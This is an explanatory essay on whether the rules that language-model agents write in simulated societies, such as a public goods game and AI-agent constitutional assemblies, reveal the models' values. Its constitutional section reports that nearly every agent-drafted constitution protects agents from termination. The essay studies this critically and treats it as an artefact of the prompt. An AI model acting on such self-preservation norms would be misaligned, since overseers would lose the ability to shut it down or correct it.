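# Reading a Model's Values from the Rules Its Agents Write for Themselves

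## Language-model agents and the societies built to test them

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose actions and carry them out. Since 2023 researchers have been putting groups of these agents into simulated societies, software environments where the agents talk, trade, vote or fight under rules that an experimenter sets. In some of these societies the agents also draft constitutions and other rules of their own, tax one another, and develop shared habits that nobody planned.

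Some researchers treat the rules that agents write for themselves as evidence about the underlying model. They reason that if agents running on one model keep passing the same sort of law, the model probably has a lasting preference for it. But the agents may instead be following the experimenter's instructions, playing the characters the experimenter gave them, or repeating human law from the model's training data. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of what an agent is and how its rules come about.

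### From predicting text to acting

A language model is a function that takes a text and returns, for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), the probability that that token comes next. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages by which developers produce such a function.

Pre-training comes first and takes the longest, months for a large commercial model. The developers start from random parameters and a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, with extra weight on sources such as Wikipedia and books. Training then adjusts the parameters $\Theta$ to increase

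$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can see. The sum is high when the model gave a high probability to whatever token actually came next. A model that has met the American Bill of Rights often enough will put nearly all its probability on "religion" after the words "Congress shall make no law respecting an establishment of". So by the time anyone asks a model for a law, it has already absorbed a great many of them.

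A pre-trained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. To fix that, developers fine-tune it on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning follows. People, or another model used in their place, compare candidate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers' views about politeness, caution and fairness enter most directly at this stage. A normative disposition is a tendency to favour certain rules or conduct across a range of situations. If a developer gave a model one on purpose, they most likely did so during fine-tuning, though pre-training could also leave one by accident.

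Engineers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the answer, carries out any action the answer contains, and repeats the cycle. Actions run through tools, which are functions the model can invoke by writing their name and some arguments, for instance to send a message or cast a vote. The model keeps no record from one call to the next, so an agent's memory consists of text that the harness saves and pastes into later prompts.

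A model's context is everything it reads at a given call. Much of the context is the brief, which is everything the experimenter tells the agents, including the task, the description of the world and the goals. The brief often assigns each agent a persona, meaning a character or role such as a shopkeeper or a libertarian. Verbs like "propose" and "vote" are shorthand in this literature. For example, an agent votes when the model produces text that the harness counts as a vote.

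### One rule, from proposal to law

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) published their full prompts in *Internal vs. External*, so readers can follow a single rule from start to finish. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, play 40 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every agent receives 10 tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among the surviving players. If all six contribute everything, each ends the round with 15 tokens. If one keeps its 10 while the others contribute everything, it ends with 22.5 and the others with 12.5. Every ten rounds, a piece of software called the Overseer eliminates the poorest player. The agents' brief includes all of this, along with the advice that an agent must accumulate wealth to survive.

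The agents start with a blank constitution. Every ten rounds the game pauses and the harness sends each agent a prompt containing the current constitution, a summary of how the group has done, and questions such as whether any rule is counterproductive and what explains the eliminations. An agent may propose up to two amendments by filling in a form that specifies whether to add, modify or repeal a rule, the rule's name, the exact wording that agents will read, a priority, and a justification.

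Suppose one agent proposes a minimum contribution of seven tokens, a rule that did appear in these experiments. The harness shows the proposal to all the surviving agents. They do not debate it, because the researchers switched that phase off. Each agent votes yea, nay or abstain and gives a short reason, and the amendment passes if the yeas outnumber the nays. The harness then adds the rule to the constitution, which it pastes into every agent's prompt under a heading about behavioural guidelines. When the next round begins, each agent reads the rules of the game, its own wealth and the seven-token minimum, and then decides how much to contribute.

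Mechanically, the law is just another sentence in the agent's context, so the software does not stop the agent from paying three. Niranjani and colleagues describe rules of this type as depending on voluntary compliance.

The agents also read the experimenter's wording at every step. The voting prompt lists things to consider, and the first is whether the amendment will "improve society stability and cooperation". An agent that votes for the seven-token minimum may favour cooperation, or it may just be applying the criterion in the prompt. Six yeas from six copies of one model are also not six independent judgements, so a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of a rule's merits than it would be in a human assembly, though it may be better evidence about the model.

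### Constitutions, taxes and unwritten norms

People use the word "rule" for several different products of these experiments, and the products are not equally good evidence of anything.

A drafted constitution sets out rights, duties and procedures. For example, in *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had one model play all the members of an assembly that writes a bill of rights for an imaginary nation of AI agents. Such a text is easy to collect and compare with human constitutions. An agent also gives up nothing by writing a generous clause.

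A tax or penalty moves resources only if something collects it. The agents in the public goods game also adopted a 5% penalty for contributing too little, but the game gave them no action for levying it, so it was never collected. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), by contrast, agents share a limited resource and propose laws that the software executes. Before the vote, a dry run shows the agents what the law would do. In the baseline condition of one game, pooled over eight models with five random seeds each, the agents enacted 160 of 459 proposed catch limits and 57 of 243 welfare laws. They enacted two of the 91 exile proposals in which the dry run had named the member to be exiled. In a vote like that, agents can see whom the law would harm, which is rarely true of a bill of rights. The approval of catch limits, however, may reflect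 only competent play, because overuse ruins a shared resource for everyone.

Norms are regularities of behaviour that a group maintains by rewarding conformity or penalising deviation. No agent writes them down, so a researcher has to infer them from logs of what the agents did. This is difficult because agents that share a model may behave alike from the start, without any reward or penalty, and a researcher could mistake the model's tendencies for a group norm.

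### Smallville

That problem was already visible in the simulation that most of this work builds on. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated Smallville, a town in the style of the game The Sims, with 25 agents running on a version of ChatGPT. The brief gave each agent a one-paragraph persona. John Lin, for instance, runs a pharmacy, loves his family and likes to discuss local politics with his friend Tom Moreno. The harness split the paragraph into phrases and stored each one as an early memory.

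The main engineering difficulty was length, because an agent's experiences soon outgrow what fits into a prompt. Park and colleagues dealt with it through a memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything the agent perceives, written in plain sentences. Before a decision, the harness scores every record in the list:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

with each term rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the harness last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model itself supplies when the record is new; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the situation at hand. The highest-scoring records go into the prompt, as many as will fit.

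Two further processes, reflection and planning, use the stream. In reflection, which happened two or three times per game day, the harness gives the model the 100 latest records and prompts it for general questions it could answer from them. The harness then retrieves memories relevant to those questions and prompts the model for conclusions that cite the supporting records. One conclusion was that Klaus Mueller, a student, is dedicated to his research. Conclusions go back into the stream, so later reflections can build on them. Planning prevents repetition, such as Klaus eating lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. The model sketches the day in five to eight blocks and then breaks these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, which it can revise when something happens.

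This design matters for studying laws because a rule stored only in a Smallville agent's memory stream would sometimes be left out of the context in favor of everyday memories. For example, Rajiv Patel, one of the townspeople, had heard about a candidate in the local election, but when the researchers asked him about the election, he said he had not been following it closely. In the public goods game, by contrast, the constitution is in every prompt.

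Park and colleagues planted the news that Isabella Rodriguez wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party and that Sam Moore was running for mayor, then ran the agents for two game days. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about the candidacy. The researchers confirmed from the agents' memory streams that the news had spread through conversation. The proportion of pairs who knew each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Isabella invited twelve agents to the party and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

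In a separate test, 100 human evaluators ranked agents' interview answers by believability. Answers from the full design ranked above those from every version with a component removed, and above those crowdworkers had written in character. But believability measures how human the behaviour looks, and a model can look very human without favouring one kind of rule over another.

The agents in Smallville made no laws. They discussed the election at length, some supporting Sam Moore and some opposing him, but Park and colleagues report no vote and describe no procedure by which the agents could have adopted a rule. The agents also had trouble following unwritten rules. Some walked into shops after closing time, or into a dormitory bathroom that another agent was already using. Park and colleagues suggest putting the norm in the agents' context by writing it into the description of the place,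 such as calling the bathroom a "one-person bathroom".

Agents throughout the town were strikingly polite. Mei Lin greeted her own husband with formal pleasantries, and Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her. Park and colleagues report no reward for politeness and no penalty for rudeness, and they suspect that the manners came from instruction tuning, the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because all 25 agents ran on the same model. They recommend that future simulations vary the model.

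### Money, votes and amendable rules

Later societies added the missing institutions. *Project Sid* (2024), set in the game Minecraft, had agents vote on amendments to a constitution, which the harness then rewrote and showed to them again. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a currency they need to stay alive, a town hall where a proposal passes with 70% approval, and a seed constitution, a set of rules that the experimenter writes in advance and the agents may amend. Because the agents depend on money, they can pass a law that makes some of them poorer. Researchers can also compare the rules at the start and end of a run, one complete execution of the experiment, and count what the agents added.

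These societies also made it practical to do what Park and colleagues had recommended. Akkil and colleagues ran the same town on models from four different developers, and Ricaud and Galushko ran their assembly on six model families, a family being one developer's line of models, such as Claude, Gemini or Mistral. Different models produced different rules. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the legal ideas a model generates reveal values it took in through training. Because the brief was held fixed, the model is the obvious place to look for the difference, but models also differ in which legal texts they absorbed, how faithfully they play a persona and how well they understand the game. Two runs of the same model can also differ by chance. It is therefore unclear what researchers learn about the models when agents of one write different rules from agents of another.

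## The argument from a written rule to a model's values

Ricaud and Galushko get from a drafted clause to a model's values in one sentence of their introduction. The full argument is longer. For a model M and a rule R, it runs:

1. Agents running on M wrote R.
2. The brief did not dictate R.
3. R is not merely what the assigned persona would want.
4. R is not merely recalled text.
5. R recurs when the set-up changes.
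6. R fits how M's agents act.

Therefore M is disposed to favour R.

One of their assemblies drafted a clause under which every agent contributes about 2% of its idle computing time to a common pool. The first premise needs some care here, because a persona called the Secretary drafts the final text from a summary of the debate and the closing arguments, so the clause may match no debater's own proposal. The brief required the agents to cover negative rights, positive rights, protections for vulnerable groups, and obligations and red lines, so they had to include some obligation, but not this one. (A clause protecting vulnerable agents would fail the second premise.) One of the debaters was a Communitarian, and a communitarian would obviously want a common pool. The agents seem less likely to have recalled the clause from existing law, since clauses about shared resources are the least similar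 to human law by Ricaud and Galushko's measure of textual similarity. Mistral's agents, by contrast, reproduced the definition of consent in the EU's data protection regulation almost word for word. A single clause cannot show recurrence, so it cannot support both of the last two premises, and the agents had no computing time to give, so nobody can check whether they would have contributed any.

The argument works by elimination. The premises about the brief, the persona and recalled text each rule out a rival explanation for the rule, and the premises about recurrence and conduct add positive evidence. Someone could accept all six premises and still doubt the conclusion, because an explanation that nobody has listed might produce the same rule. If a premise fails, the evidence is lost, but the conclusion could still be true. For example, if a brief orders agents to ban theft, their ban is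 no evidence of M's values, but M's agents might have banned theft without the order.

### What it means to favour a rule

The conclusion is that M is "disposed" to favour R. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes dispositions with conditionals of the form "if condition C holds, object O is likely to enter state S". Salt is soluble, for example, because it tends to dissolve when put in water. A character trait is a cluster of such conditionals. Hot-tempered people get angry at small provocations, cool off slowly and show frustration quickly, and being hot-tempered means fitting this pattern well enough.

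Schwitzgebel argues that belief has the same structure. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to go to the fridge when they want one, to offer one to a thirsty guest, and to be surprised if the beer is gone. None of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and a person who has only some of them is an in-between case. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) extends the account to attitudes in general, including valuing kindness over intelligence.

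The same approach makes the idea of a normative disposition more exact. M is disposed to favour R if, over a wide range of briefs, personas and settings, its agents tend to do most of the following: propose R or something equivalent, vote for it, argue against its repeal, object when others break it, follow it even when that puts them at a disadvantage, and apply the reason behind it to cases its wording doesn't cover. This is a matter of degree, so researchers should ask how strongly M favours R and over what range of situations.

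All such tendencies hold only when nothing interferes. In Schwitzgebel's example, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to offer any to a guest. His silence does not count against the belief, because he deviates from the usual pattern only in a narrow set of circumstances. An agent playing a tyrant might vote against R for a similar reason. If M's agents return to R once the experimenter removes the persona, the vote resembles Joe's silence. If they abandon R under most personas, the disposition was weak from the start. Schwitzgebel doubts that any explicit rule can separate excused deviations from real ones, so he relies on practised judgement. Such judgement is tolerable in everyday life but risky in an experiment, because a researcher who hopes to find a value can excuse every run in which it fails to appear. Listing the acceptable excuses before the runs begin would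 help.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), Schwitzgebel adds that neither internal architecture nor causal history matters to belief, provided the pattern is robust. If valuing works like this, the premises about the brief, the persona and recalled text matter because R's origin helps predict whether R will recur. A rule that came from the brief will probably vanish when the brief changes, a rule that came from the persona will probably vanish when the persona changes, and a recited rule will probably vanish when the agents face a case that the original text does not cover. An experimenter who varied all these things widely enough could observe recurrence directly and drop the three premises, but in practice nobody varies everything.

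The argument does not require consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks full belief includes conscious experience, so a system without any would be an in-between believer at best. For such systems he suggests the word "belief*", which covers behaviour and any cognitive states definable through behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the name "narrow dispositionalism" for accounts of belief and desire that leave out experience. The conclusion about M needs only a narrow account, and none of the six premises mentions a conscious commitment to R.

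Even belief* requires consistency. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 in early 2025 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes favoured waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. He concluded that it probably had no belief* on the subject. That model is well out of date, but the same standard applies to its successors.

### Opinions and choices

A disposition is also more than a stated opinion, which is whatever a model outputs when someone asks for its view. Schwitzgebel (2017) argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that a person who sincerely agrees that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid does not fully believe it unless they also live accordingly. By that standard, if agents write a bill of rights that requires them to give up nothing, it is closer to a stated opinion than its legal form suggests.

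Choices are better evidence. Economists call the ranking that an observer infers from someone's choices a revealed preference, and Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared such rankings with the reasons that models gave. They had four models choose between pairs of options, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. In the policy version the attributes were effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation, and the prompt asked which option would most improve a community's outcome over five years. For each model and theme, they used the choices on 400 problems to fit the equation

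$$\text{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

where $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's lead over B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. On fresh problems the equation predicted 80.4% of choices. The prompt also asked for the single most important attribute, and the model's answer matched the one that contributed most in the equation only 61.0% of the time.

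Some of that mismatch comes from near-ties between attributes, where naming either would be reasonable. But Freedman and Toni also took 314 cases in which the stated and inferred attributes differed, and deleted the two attributes from the problem one at a time. Deleting the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and deleting the stated one changed it in 36.0%. If agents that write laws are similar, the justification on an amendment form is a poor guide to why an agent proposed the amendment, and the agent's record of proposals and votes is a better one.

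A revealed preference is not necessarily a disposition. Freedman and Toni describe the priorities they found as probabilistic and local, and do not claim that they extend beyond simple paired choices. The prompt also gave the model the objective of improving a community's outcome, so a model that weights safety heavily may be expressing a view about how to achieve that objective rather than valuing safety itself.

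### A lawyer, a novelist, a student and a legislator

People also write rules they do not favour. A lawyer might draft a lease that forbids pets because the landlord asked for it, and it would be a mistake to read the lease as her opinion. Rule 1.2(b) of the American Model Rules of Professional Conduct provides that representing a client does not amount to endorsing the client's views. Warner (2021), in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, describes it as a rule of "attorney amorality", and *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation*, the version on a Kansas court's website, has the same wording as the Model Rule. The lawyer's case fails the premise about the brief because the landlord asked for the ban. Her lease may still contain some evidence about her in the parts where the landlord gave no instructions. If she keeps adding a generous notice period that no client requested, she probably thinks tenants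 deserve one. Comparing different models under one brief relies on the same idea.

When a novelist writes a penal code for a tyrant, the code reflects the character, so it is very little evidence of the novelist's own values. If her tyrants, saints and shopkeepers all punish liars with unusual severity, a reader might reasonably start to wonder whether she shares that attitude. The equivalent test for agents is to give one model many personas and look for rules that it writes under all of them.

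A student can answer a question on free speech by reciting a memorised answer. An examiner can detect this by changing the question so that the memorised answer no longer fits. A student who understands the material will adapt the answer, while one who only memorised it will probably repeat it anyway. Passing this test shows understanding but not agreement, since a student can correctly apply a theory of free speech they think is wrong. A student who recites an answer may still believe it, just as people sincerely recite creeds they did not write.

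The legislator who trades votes is a harder case. She votes for a dam that she considers wasteful, and in return a colleague votes for a hospital in her district. Nobody dictated her vote, she is playing no character, and she copied nothing, so she satisfies the second, third and fourth premises. Only a check for recurrence would show that she doesn't value the dam, because her support for it ends when the bargain does. Her vote does reveal that she values the hospital. Agents that can bargain could produce such laws, and a researcher who read only the statute book would attribute the wrong preference to the model.

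Unlike the people discussed above, the person described in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) tests the premise about conduct. This person sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal, yet often acts and reacts as if they were not. Schwitzgebel treats this as an in-between case. A model would be one too if its agents drafted the same equality clause under every brief and then favoured some members over others.

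### Where an agent's goals come from

People who know the lawyer can usually guess what lease she would write for herself, because they have seen her outside the office. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) makes a similar point about laboratory games. Experimenters set payoffs for human subjects too, but they already know a lot about what people care about outside the game, and they have very little such knowledge about language models.

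Anagnou and Salge define a stake as anything an agent acts as if it cares about. A context-level stake exists only while the text that supplies it is in the agent's context. Niranjani and colleagues create one in their public goods game by telling agents that they must accumulate wealth to survive. An emulated stake comes from training and is stored in the model's parameters, so it persists across contexts. Anagnou and Salge's main example is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. A model first answered a question correctly, then saw it again in a fresh prompt where every other participant in a simulated discussion gave the same wrong answer. In many cases the model switched to that answer, although the prompt offered no reward for agreeing. Instruction tuning reduced this conformity, which suggests to Anagnou and Salge that it came from pre-training.

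This distinction shows that the second premise is too weak. For an agent that needs wealth to survive, proposing a minimum contribution may be just competent play, like approving a catch limit. The premise is still satisfied, because the brief never mentioned the rule. It should instead require that the brief neither dictate R nor supply a goal that R obviously serves.

To separate the two kinds of stake, Anagnou and Salge propose running matched experiments, one with value-laden instructions and one with an explicit payoff, and attributing the difference in behaviour to emulated stakes. Value-laden instructions leave the model to decide what matters. Examples are the question "what do you recommend choosing?" and the bare statement that the agent is in a Japanese listening bar. Laurito and colleagues used such instructions when they asked models to choose between products, papers and films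 described by humans and by language models. With no payoff, the models picked the machine-written descriptions more often than human raters did. Anagnou and Salge would also run base and fine-tuned versions of the same model to find out at which stage of training a stake arose.

The public goods game could be run in two versions. One would keep the tokens and the eliminations, and the other would describe six neighbours with a shared fund and ask for recommended rules. If a minimum contribution appeared only in the version with tokens, the payoff would be enough to explain it. If the rules for the neighbours also included a minimum, or exempted the poorest member, the payoff could not be the reason, and an emulated stake would be a serious candidate.

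Other factors would confound the comparison, however. A model may recognise a familiar game even when it is described differently. Anagnou and Salge raise this worry about a simulation of the El Farol Bar problem, a standard puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar. The agents behaved the same after the experimenters removed the bar's name, but the model could still have recognised the puzzle from its structure. Words like "neighbours" and "shared fund" also tend to encourage generosity, so an experimenter would need to try several wordings before attributing the generosity to the model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) attributes the values a model expresses to its parameters, prompt and reasoning acting together. On that view, no instruction, however open, would isolate the influence of the parameters.

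### When the author is a group

So far R has had a single author, but agents in simulated societies usually make rules by voting, and a group can adopt a rule that none of its members favours. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers who own a company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

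| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three workers would reject the sacrifice if they voted on it directly. But if they vote on the three questions separately and the company bases its decision on the results, a majority answers yes to each question and the company adopts the sacrifice. An outsider who inferred the workers' values from that policy would be wrong about all three workers.

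Other procedures for combining judgements have the same problem as majority voting. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can guarantee collective judgements that are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence if it accepts every possible combination of rational individual judgements, gives each member equal weight and treats all propositions alike.

Now suppose that the three voters are copies of one model, read the same prompt, and always return the model's most probable answer. Their rows in the table are then identical, every vote is unanimous, and the group's decision matches each member's. List and Pettit mention this kind of convergence as one way out of their paradox, which cannot arise if the same majority accepts every premise.

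Actual copies are less uniform, because they may have different personas and memories, and because the software usually samples answers at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose each copy answers yes to each of the three questions with probability 0.7, independently, and supports the sacrifice only if it answers yes to all three. A single copy then supports it with probability $0.7^3 \approx 0.34$. When three copies vote question by question, each question gets a majority of yes votes with probability 0.784, and all three questions do with probability $0.784^3 \approx 0.48$. With 25 copies, this last probability rises to about 0.95. A large assembly would pass the measure in nearly every run, even though each member rejects it about two times in three. The result would look very stable because of the voting procedure.

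Discussion can distort the result further. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that when populations of agents played a simple coordination game, interaction could amplify individual agents' biases, introduce new ones or override the model's own preference. The most useful documents for studying M may therefore be those that agents write before reading one another's. Ricaud and Galushko's protocol produces some of these, because each debater first drafts three or four articles alone, but the debaters write these drafts in character.

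## Constitutions drafted by assemblies of agents

In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, debaters write articles alone, and the Secretary draws on them to write the constitution three phases later. How much the constitution reveals about the model therefore depends partly on what happens in between.

### Five phases and a Secretary

Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 sessions in April 2026. In each session, one model played every role: a neutral Secretary and five debaters called the Idealist, the Pragmatist, the Libertarian, the Communitarian and the Global Digital Rights Expert. Half of the sessions also included an authoritarian antagonist, the "Hegemon". The Expert could search four documents on digital rights, including a European Union declaration, and the Hegemon could search three texts on authoritarian constitutions.

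The researchers varied only two parts of the brief, whether the Hegemon was present and whether humans "can" or "cannot" access the virtual world that the agents are writing for. They ran four of the models through each of the four combinations twice. They ran the other two, Z-AI's GLM-4.5-Air and Elephant Alpha, whose developer was anonymous, through each combination once.

Every session has five phases:

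1. Each debater drafts three or four articles without seeing anyone else's. The Secretary pools them and removes duplicates and names.
2. Every debater reacts to the anonymous pool. The Secretary maps where they agree and where they conflict, and writes a summary.
3. Each debater reads the summary and makes a final argument.
4. The Secretary drafts the constitution from its own map and the final arguments, without the original proposals. It has to fit everything into two to four articles of three to five points each.
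5. Each debater votes for or against every point and gives reasons, and the Secretary counts the votes.

The 627 clauses that Ricaud and Galushko analyse all come from the drafts written in the fourth phase. The 3,447 votes in the fifth phase could not change those drafts, so a clause that the debaters disliked would still be in the data. A constitution can have at most 20 points and averages about 16, so the Secretary has to choose which topics to include. Some of the Secretary's vote reports were wrong, and where a report had failed, the researchers took the votes from the debaters' own output.

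### What nearly every assembly wrote

Ricaud and Galushko sorted the clauses into 11 themes and 50 subcategories. They derived these categories from the clauses, with help from two Claude models, because they wanted to detect ideas that human law lacks.

All 40 constitutions forbid "digital slavery", meaning the subjugation of an agent's consciousness, and 38 deal with ending an agent, usually by protecting it from arbitrary termination. The integrity of an agent's identity, a guaranteed minimum of computing resources and special protection for vulnerable agents are also among the most common topics. Due process and bans on irreversible environmental harm and on deceptive or deliberately opaque designs each appear in about 88% of sessions. Ricaud and Galushko call this shared core a constitutional floor. Apart from the Hegemon, the debaters hardly ever voted against it.

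The floor is less revealing than its consistency suggests. Ricaud and Galushko connect its central part to the task prompt, and most of it fits the headings that the prompt required. Freedom from termination is an obvious negative right, guaranteed computing an obvious positive one, and slavery an obvious red line. The termination clauses aren't a sign that the models want to keep running, since a model that didn't want this would probably write the same clauses if asked for the basic rights of AI agents. The environmental ban is a little more surprising because the prompt doesn't mention an environment, but almost anything could fit under "red lines".

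The termination clauses also lack detail. Ricaud and Galushko found 86 of them, and only 18 specify who may end an agent. Another 27 require due process or a judicial process without naming anyone to run it. Two-fifths of the 86 contain no test beyond the word "arbitrary", and remedies such as reinstatement or compensation appear in only ten sessions. Such vague clauses make it hard to predict what the same agents would do in an actual case, because two assemblies with identical bans on arbitrary termination could still disagree about every termination they reviewed.

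### Differences between the models

Beyond the minimum they share, the constitutions differ. The table lists the model behind each family name, its number of sessions and the themes that stand out in its clauses.

| Family | Model | Sessions | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | existential integrity; 20% on red lines and harm |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 20% on red lines and harm |
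| GPT-OSS | GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | fairly even; 12% on cognitive autonomy |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 8 | non-discrimination, data sovereignty, governance; about 8% on red lines |
| Z-AI | GLM-4.5-Air | 4 | 50% on cognitive autonomy; about 8% on red lines |
| Elephant | Elephant Alpha | 4 | fairly even |

Ricaud and Galushko conclude that each family has a "reproducible normative signature". Since the cast and most of the brief were the same for every family, this signature is the strongest evidence in the study that the model itself affects the rules.

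The percentages depend on someone deciding which theme each clause belongs to. To check this, both researchers independently coded 100 clauses, and they chose the same theme for 64 of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of such agreement, corrects for matches that would occur by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.600 implies a $p_e$ of about 0.10. The Claude coder matched the researchers' agreed answers about equally well, with a kappa of 0.619.

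The coding is reliable enough to detect large differences between families. If coders make the same mistakes on every family's clauses, the errors tend to reduce those differences, so they are unlikely to have created the gap between 50% and 12%. Smaller differences are less certain, particularly in the three themes that Ricaud and Galushko found hardest to distinguish from similar themes: existential integrity, governance and algorithmic transparency. DeepSeek's profile depends on existential integrity and Mistral's depends partly on governance, but the theme that dominates Z-AI's constitutions is not one of the three.

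### How much of a signature?

Four or eight sessions per family is a small sample, and the number of clauses makes it look bigger than it is. Clauses in one constitution are not independent, because one Secretary wrote them all from one debate. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance of a percentage by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of clauses per constitution and $\rho$ measures how alike clauses from the same constitution are. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2, which is only an illustration. With 16 clauses per constitution the factor is 4, and Z-AI's 60 or so clauses are worth about 16 independent ones. The gap between Z-AI and GPT-OSS on cognitive autonomy is then about 2.7 standard errors, which is still substantial, although it is also one of the most extreme among many possible comparisons. The gap between DeepSeek's 20% and Mistral's 8% on red lines is only about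 1.4 standard errors, and chance could easily produce it. The transcripts and clauses are public, so anyone can replace the assumed $\rho$ with a measured one.

So at least some of these models probably do write different constitutions in this assembly, but the design doesn't support calling the differences "reproducible" in any stronger sense. Z-AI and Elephant never repeated a combination of conditions. Every session had the same five regular debaters, and the brief changed only in whether humans could enter. The sessions therefore support the premise about recurrence only in its weakest form, because recurrence under a nearly identical set-up is not much of a test. Each family also consists of a single model. Gemini 2.5 Flash may not write like other Gemini models, and nobody would expect a small Mistral model to match the developer's largest one.

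"Normative" is doubtful for a different reason. The percentages measure what the clauses are about, but a disposition to favour a rule is about which side the model takes. Two constitutions could each devote a tenth of their clauses to self-replication, one granting a right to it and the other imposing a quota, and their profiles would look the same. Ricaud and Galushko set out to show that models differ in the themes they select, and they say they did not measure what kind of legal bias each model has. "Topic profile" might be a better name for what they found, though even as a record of topics it is rough, because each clause gets only one label. Every constitution bans digital slavery, but only 12 clauses carry that label, since most of the other clauses with the ban also deal with termination or identity and went under those headings.

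It is also unclear whether a profile reflects the debaters or the Secretary. Z-AI's debaters may have talked constantly about cognitive autonomy, or they may have talked about many things and its Secretary kept picking that one. Ricaud and Galushko already have material that could distinguish these possibilities. For another purpose, they had outside models redraft every session's constitution from the same debates. If half the clauses in the redrafts from Z-AI's debates were still about cognitive autonomy, the emphasis would have to come from the debaters.

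### What the procedure contributed

Ricaud and Galushko traced clauses to the first-phase proposals by measuring similarity of wording and meaning. About half of the constitutional material closely resembled a proposal from its own session. Of the clauses they could trace, 36% came from the Digital Rights Expert, compared with about 15% from each of the other regular debaters.

The researchers attribute this to their software, which ran the personas in alphabetical order of file name. The Expert's file came first, so the Expert proposed first and headed the Secretary's pooled list in all 40 sessions. The explanation is plausible, but the Expert was also the only regular debater with documents to search. The Hegemon had documents too, and it supplied 7% of traceable clauses, which is about an ordinary share given that it attended only half the sessions. Access to documents alone therefore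 does not seem to bring influence, but the comparison is partial, because the Hegemon's scholarly texts on authoritarianism are less useful for writing a bill of rights than the Expert's declaration of digital rights. Shuffling the order would separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of having documents. Under either explanation, a factor unrelated to the model's values more than doubled one persona's share of the text.

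To measure the effect of debate, Ricaud and Galushko had outside models redraft each session's constitution twice, once from the first-phase proposals alone and once from the later reactions and arguments. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each served as Secretary and wrote both versions. After debate, clauses on non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9% of the total, and clauses on existential integrity from 11.2% to 13.2%. Transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5% and cognitive autonomy from 20.5% to 18.4%. These shifts are larger than chance would produce, but all are under three percentage points, so debate matters much less than the choice of model appears to.

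The Hegemon had no detectable effect on the mix of themes. Some models didn't play it as an opponent at all, but even a determined Hegemon was only one of six participants and had no control over the draft.

Changing a word in the brief may have had a larger effect. Provisions about humans appear in 9 of the 20 constitutions for a world open to humans, and in 4 of the 20 for a closed one. A two-sided Fisher exact test gives p of about 0.18, so a gap at least this wide would appear nearly one time in five if access made no difference. The experiment is too small to show whether the wording mattered. The differences between model families are more striking here. Gemini's agents wrote 18 of the 33 clauses that mention humans, and Mistral's wrote 9.

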